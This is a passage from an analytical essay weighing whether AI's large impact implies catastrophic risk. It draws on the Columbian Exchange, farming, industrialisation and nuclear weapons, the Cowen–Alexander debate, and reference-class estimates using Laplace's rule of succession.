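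Leaving the house has vast unforeseeable effects, but so does staying at home, so staying at home offers no protection. Suppose the chance of a terrible war next century is 10% whether or not someone goes out today, but going out reshuffles events so thoroughly that whether war happens if they go out is independent of whether it happens if they stay in. There is then a 9% chance of a war that happens only if they go out, and a 9% chance of one that happens only if they stay in. These chances are equal, so going out doesn't raise the risk of war, despite its enormous impact.

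The bell-curve illustration has a weakness for the same reason. It measures how much worse the world might be with a technology than without it, so in the example of going out, it would count the wars that going out causes but leave out the ones it prevents. A wide spread of possible effects is not enough to show that a technology makes catastrophe more likely. There must also be a reason to think that the world is more dangerous with the technology than without it.

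People often have such reasons. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, replied to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, and that people can know this without tracing every effect. Drunk and sober driving both change who will be born, but drunk driving predictably kills more people on the road.

There are specific reasons to think AI is dangerous. For example, it might make it easier to design a deadly virus, and there is no equally plausible way that doing without AI would make this easier to the same degree. But AI could also reduce the danger by speeding up vaccines and the detection of new diseases, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cited evidence that rising incomes lead societies to spend more on safety and make war less likely. Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for situations like this, where there are good reasons on each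 side but they differ in kind and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example was giving out bednets against malaria, which saves children but also affects population size, with consequences that people assess very differently. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and holds that cluelessness is a worse problem than she allowed, which would make the overall balance for AI even harder to judge.

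People therefore have reason to think AI is dangerous, though it is much less clear that it raises the total risk of catastrophe. It can deserve precautions even if it doesn't. A heart operation may improve a patient's chance of survival and still carry a 2% chance of killing them, and the surgeon should try to reduce that risk.

But all these reasons concern what AI might do, and a person who knew only that its impact would be large would have none of them. A defender could reply that a large impact is itself a reason for concern, because there are more ways to break a working society than to improve it. Similarly, changing one random character in a computer program may do no harm, but changing a thousand will almost certainly stop it from running. The reply has some force, but people don't adopt technologies at random. They keep what works and repair or abandon what doesn't, as long as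 they have time to notice a mistake and can still undo it. They will usually have that time if AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they often would not in a decade like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse described.

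## What past transformations show

Several past changes were about as large as the one many people expect from AI, so they partly test the second premise. They differ in who suffered, whether humanity as a whole was in danger, and whether anyone saw the danger coming.

### The Americas after 1492

AI Impacts illustrated the argument with replicas of Columbus's ships. His 1492 voyage connected populations that had lived apart for more than ten thousand years. Europeans gained land, silver and crops such as maize and potatoes, while most of the people already living in the Americas died.

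Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas before Columbus arrived (interquartile range 44.8 to 78.2 million). Over the next century the population fell by about 90%, to roughly six million, a loss they attributed to epidemics brought by Europeans. Pruitt (2019), describing the study for History.com, put the deaths at about 56 million and also listed warfare and slavery among the causes. Perhaps half a billion people were alive in the world then, so about a tenth of humanity died.

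These figures are uncertain because nobody counted the population before the epidemics, which often spread ahead of the explorers. Mexico had no comprehensive census until 1568, 49 years after Europeans arrived. Scholars working from the same eyewitness report have estimated the population of the island of Hispaniola at anywhere from 60,000 to 8 million. But even the low ends of the ranges in Koch and colleagues' study, a starting population of 44.8 million and a loss of 87%, imply that the population fell by about 39 million.

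This was a catastrophe even on a global scale, though not an existential one, since the human population soon recovered and kept growing. In 1492 no one knew that microbes cause disease, so even a well-meaning captain could not have predicted what his crew would bring ashore. The case therefore supports the most distinctive part of the argument, that a huge change can lead to disaster in a way nobody could have foreseen. But because the example was picked for its terrible outcome, it can't show how common such outcomes are.

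It is also unclear who would be in the position of the indigenous Americans. If AI enriches some countries and ruins others, the parallel is close, but humanity survives the catastrophe. For an existential catastrophe, all humans would have to be on the losing side, with AI systems as the newcomers, which is the second species argument. AI Impacts counters that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. But in the Americas, most of the new countries began under governments led by the settlers' descendants, and the peoples who had lost their land did not get it back.

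### Farming and industry

If AI comes to replace human labour in most areas, the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution, according to Garfinkel (2023) in *The impact of artificial intelligence*. He also found that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, with different sectors changing at different times.

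Farming made cities, states and a much larger population possible. It spread over thousands of years, and no early farmer could have foreseen where it would lead. In many places early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but the human species was never in danger. Some of the harm came much later and to other people. Smallpox and measles could persist only in the large, dense populations that farming made possible, and both later killed huge numbers of people in the Americas.

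In Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose for decades while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up only after the mid-nineteenth century, as Kishtainy (2025) recounts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* Mechanised weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked eighteen hours a day for collapsing pay. Yet Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concluded that the period is not a precedent for a technology badly lowering workers' living standards. Both accounts can be right, because average wages can stagnate without falling even while pay in one trade collapses. In either case, the economic harm was well short of a catastrophe for society as a whole.

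The slow pace of industrialization helped, because it gave Parliament and the trade unions time to respond to the factories, however slowly and badly they did it. Kishtainy cites an earlier finding by Crafts that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, about half a century after James Watt's engine went on sale. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that gradual change also reveals small failures before large ones. But he admitted that warning is not enough, and gave climate change as an example of a harm that people see coming and still handle poorly. Climate change is also the most serious global danger to come directly from industrial machinery, and it became obvious only after the world depended on fossil fuels.

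Humanity survived both of these enormous revolutions, but they were slow, so they are weaker evidence about a change of the same size that takes ten years.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons created what *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls "civilization-scale tail risk", a small chance of an enormous disaster. The two bombs dropped in 1945 probably killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people, far fewer than the epidemics in the Americas. A large nuclear war would do more harm. It hasn't happened, but it remains possible as long as the arsenals exist.

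AI Impacts notes that the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, that nuclear chain reactions might be possible. His foresight did not stop governments from building the atomic bomb by 1945.

Nuclear weapons show that a new technology can endanger civilisation, but they fit badly with the idea that danger grows with impact. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale they are only narrowly transformative, one level below electricity, which has created no comparable danger. They are dangerous because they release enormous energy and were designed to destroy cities, not because they changed many areas of life.

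A defender could reply that the bomb was a product of the Industrial Revolution, which supplied the factories, the electric power and the physics. On this view, the greater transformation did produce the greater danger, but more than a century later. This reply has some merit, but it makes the premise very hard to test, because any later disaster could be blamed on industry and no period of peace, however long, would show that industry was safe.

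Makrehchi reads the record more hopefully, arguing that no past change was a singularity, a break after which existing laws and institutions stop working, and that societies absorbed even the most disruptive changes. He includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus, which he says states and markets absorbed. That fairly describes the Spanish Empire, but the Aztec and Inca empires were destroyed within a few decades of 1492. He still thinks AI could bring extreme dangers, and expects institutions to cope mainly with its typical effects.

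### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In March 2023 two bloggers disagreed about what this history implies for AI. The economist Tyler Cowen fully accepted the first premise in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that nearly all living Americans have lived without "truly radical technological change", and that AI will end this period. He expected a lot of bad disruption, but more good than bad.

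Cowen's main example was the printing press. It helped lead to the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he suggested it may have contributed to the Wars of Religion. He thought anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press, and he said much the same of fire. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and he thought nobody today can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspected that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how a future society would hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he supported work on AI safety and had funded some of it.

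The printing press and fire seem worth the harm they caused partly because the people judging them descend from those who survived it. Ocean-going ships also brought immense benefits, but someone living on Hispaniola in 1491 would have had good reason to refuse them, because the island's native population collapsed in the decades after Columbus arrived.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, when people would have no idea what to expect and would not find that reassuring.

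Alexander considered three interpretations of Cowen's reasoning. The first was that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so people should keep their estimate low until they have strong evidence. Alexander answered that there is no track record for alien starships or for AI more capable than humans. The second was that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander replied that the aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, but inventing more peaceful scenarios doesn't make the ship any safer. The third was that an unproven danger can be treated as no danger. Alexander compared this to the early coronavirus pandemic, when he said some doctors told people to relax because no study had shown that the virus could spread between humans.

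Garfinkel made a similar point in the interview with Lempel and colleagues. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't choose a design at random. Likewise, pessimists can't show that a society is likely to break just by counting the ways it could.

Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule is a form of the principle of indifference that Lenman criticised, and Alexander's own objection about counting scenarios applies to it too. But his demand that Cowen give a number and defend it is reasonable, since "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 10%.

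According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Cowen responded and Alexander replied, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's original post. There is some reason to think he had. Cowen argued for going ahead both because the future is uncertain and because standing still is impossible, and the second reason is his strongest point.

He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answered that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they at least get something in return. He is right that a future with AI should not be compared with a safe and unchanging world, as AI Impacts also suggested.

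But the end of stability doesn't settle how fast to develop AI or with what precautions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 10% without advanced AI, 12% if companies develop it slowly and test it heavily, and 20% if they race. Every option carries risk, but racing adds five times as much as developing it slowly. Cowen rejected waiting because he thought international cooperation was unachievable and feared that China would take the lead. He also expected AI to help with other existential risks and perhaps to prolong American dominance. These are all forecasts, and someone who believes that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI can't rely on them much.

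### Why the choice of past cases decides the answer

Alexander's most important objection to a low estimate was that the base rate depends on the reference class. A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class in which some outcome occurred, and the reference class is the set of past cases that a new one is assumed to resemble. Someone might point to a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and conclude that the base rate is about 0%. Alexander replied with about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species followed a less intelligent one, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*. By his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Users of LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

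The evidence from Alexander's second class is much weaker than from his first. The causes of most of these disappearances are unknown, and a species can disappear by evolving into another rather than being killed off. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated more broadly how often species die out because a much more capable one arises, using evidence such as the loss of large animals after humans arrived. The estimates ranged from 0% to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. That is far below 100%, though most of those species were much less closely related to their rivals than *Homo habilis* was to *Homo erectus*.

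An old formula shows how much depends on the choice. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be a failure as

(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

The table applies the formula to several reference classes, counting extinction as a failure. The last column uses a different starting assumption, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which Freitas-Groff used for past inventions. This assumption gives more weight to risks near 0% and 100%, and changes the formula to (failures + 0.5) / (cases + 1).

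| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Laplace's rule | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Civilisation-wide transitions (farming and industry) | 2 | 0 | 25% | 17% |
| No comparable cases | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| More intelligent successor species, as Alexander counted them | 12 | 12 | 93% | 96% |

The first two rows describe the same history, since farming and steam power could both appear in a list of a hundred inventions. Humanity survived everything in both rows, but one estimate is twenty-five times the other.

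Laplace's rule assumes that every case carries the same unknown risk, that the cases are independent, and that, before any evidence, every level of risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely. None of these assumptions fits extinction well. The printing press and the hydrogen bomb did not carry the same risk. The third assumption implies that humanity had only a 1 in 101 chance of surviving a hundred major inventions, which almost nobody would have believed beforehand. With only two cases, the 25% comes mostly from this assumption, since the estimate was 50% before any evidence.

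Surviving two transitions rules out very little. If each had carried a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a one in four chance of surviving both. Surviving a hundred is more informative, because even a 3% risk each time would leave less than a 5% chance of getting through them all. Freitas-Groff's risk estimates for inventions that might have looked threatening in advance ranged from 0.61% to 6.33%. The lower estimate corresponds to about eighty harmless precedents and the higher to about seven.

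The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. If the class is farming, industry and the joining of the continents, and a failure is any catastrophe on the scale of human society, then one of the three cases was a failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance that the next case will be a failure in this sense, which is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

Freitas-Groff defends the use of reference classes against the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that supports its view. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which assumptions a high or low estimate depends on. Across all the classes, his estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from one in ten thousand to one in six, and his estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would come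 to control range from 5% to 60%. He expects the level of existential risk to fall between those two ranges, but warns that the exercise is rough and depends on many subjective choices.

The argument from large impacts relies only on the size of the change, so it can draw on other large changes, such as farming and industry. It can't draw on the fate of less intelligent species, which is relevant only if AI resembles a rival species. The reference class that best fits the argument therefore has very few cases, and none ended in human extinction.

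Humanity's survival of past transitions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction. If a thousand planets each went through two transitions, each with a 50% risk of extinction, about 250 civilisations would survive, and historians in all of them would find two transitions and no extinctions. Surviving historians would find the same record if the risk were 1%.

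The size of this effect is disputed. On one view, people should take their own existence for granted before weighing the evidence, so their survival is not evidence about the risk, and Laplace's estimate stays at 50% however many transitions they have survived. On another, people are more likely to exist if the risk was low, so their survival counts fully as evidence and the estimate falls to 25%. The first view has the strange consequence that someone who had survived a hundred rounds of Russian roulette would have learned nothing about whether the gun was loaded.

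Disasters that leave survivors are less affected by this problem, because someone remains to record them. If large changes often carried a serious risk of extinction, one might expect them to have killed a large share of humanity more often than they have. The population collapse in the Americas is a clear case, but neither farming nor industry killed people on that scale when it first spread. This is some evidence against a high risk, though it is weaker for dangers like a large nuclear war, which might happen without smaller disasters coming first.
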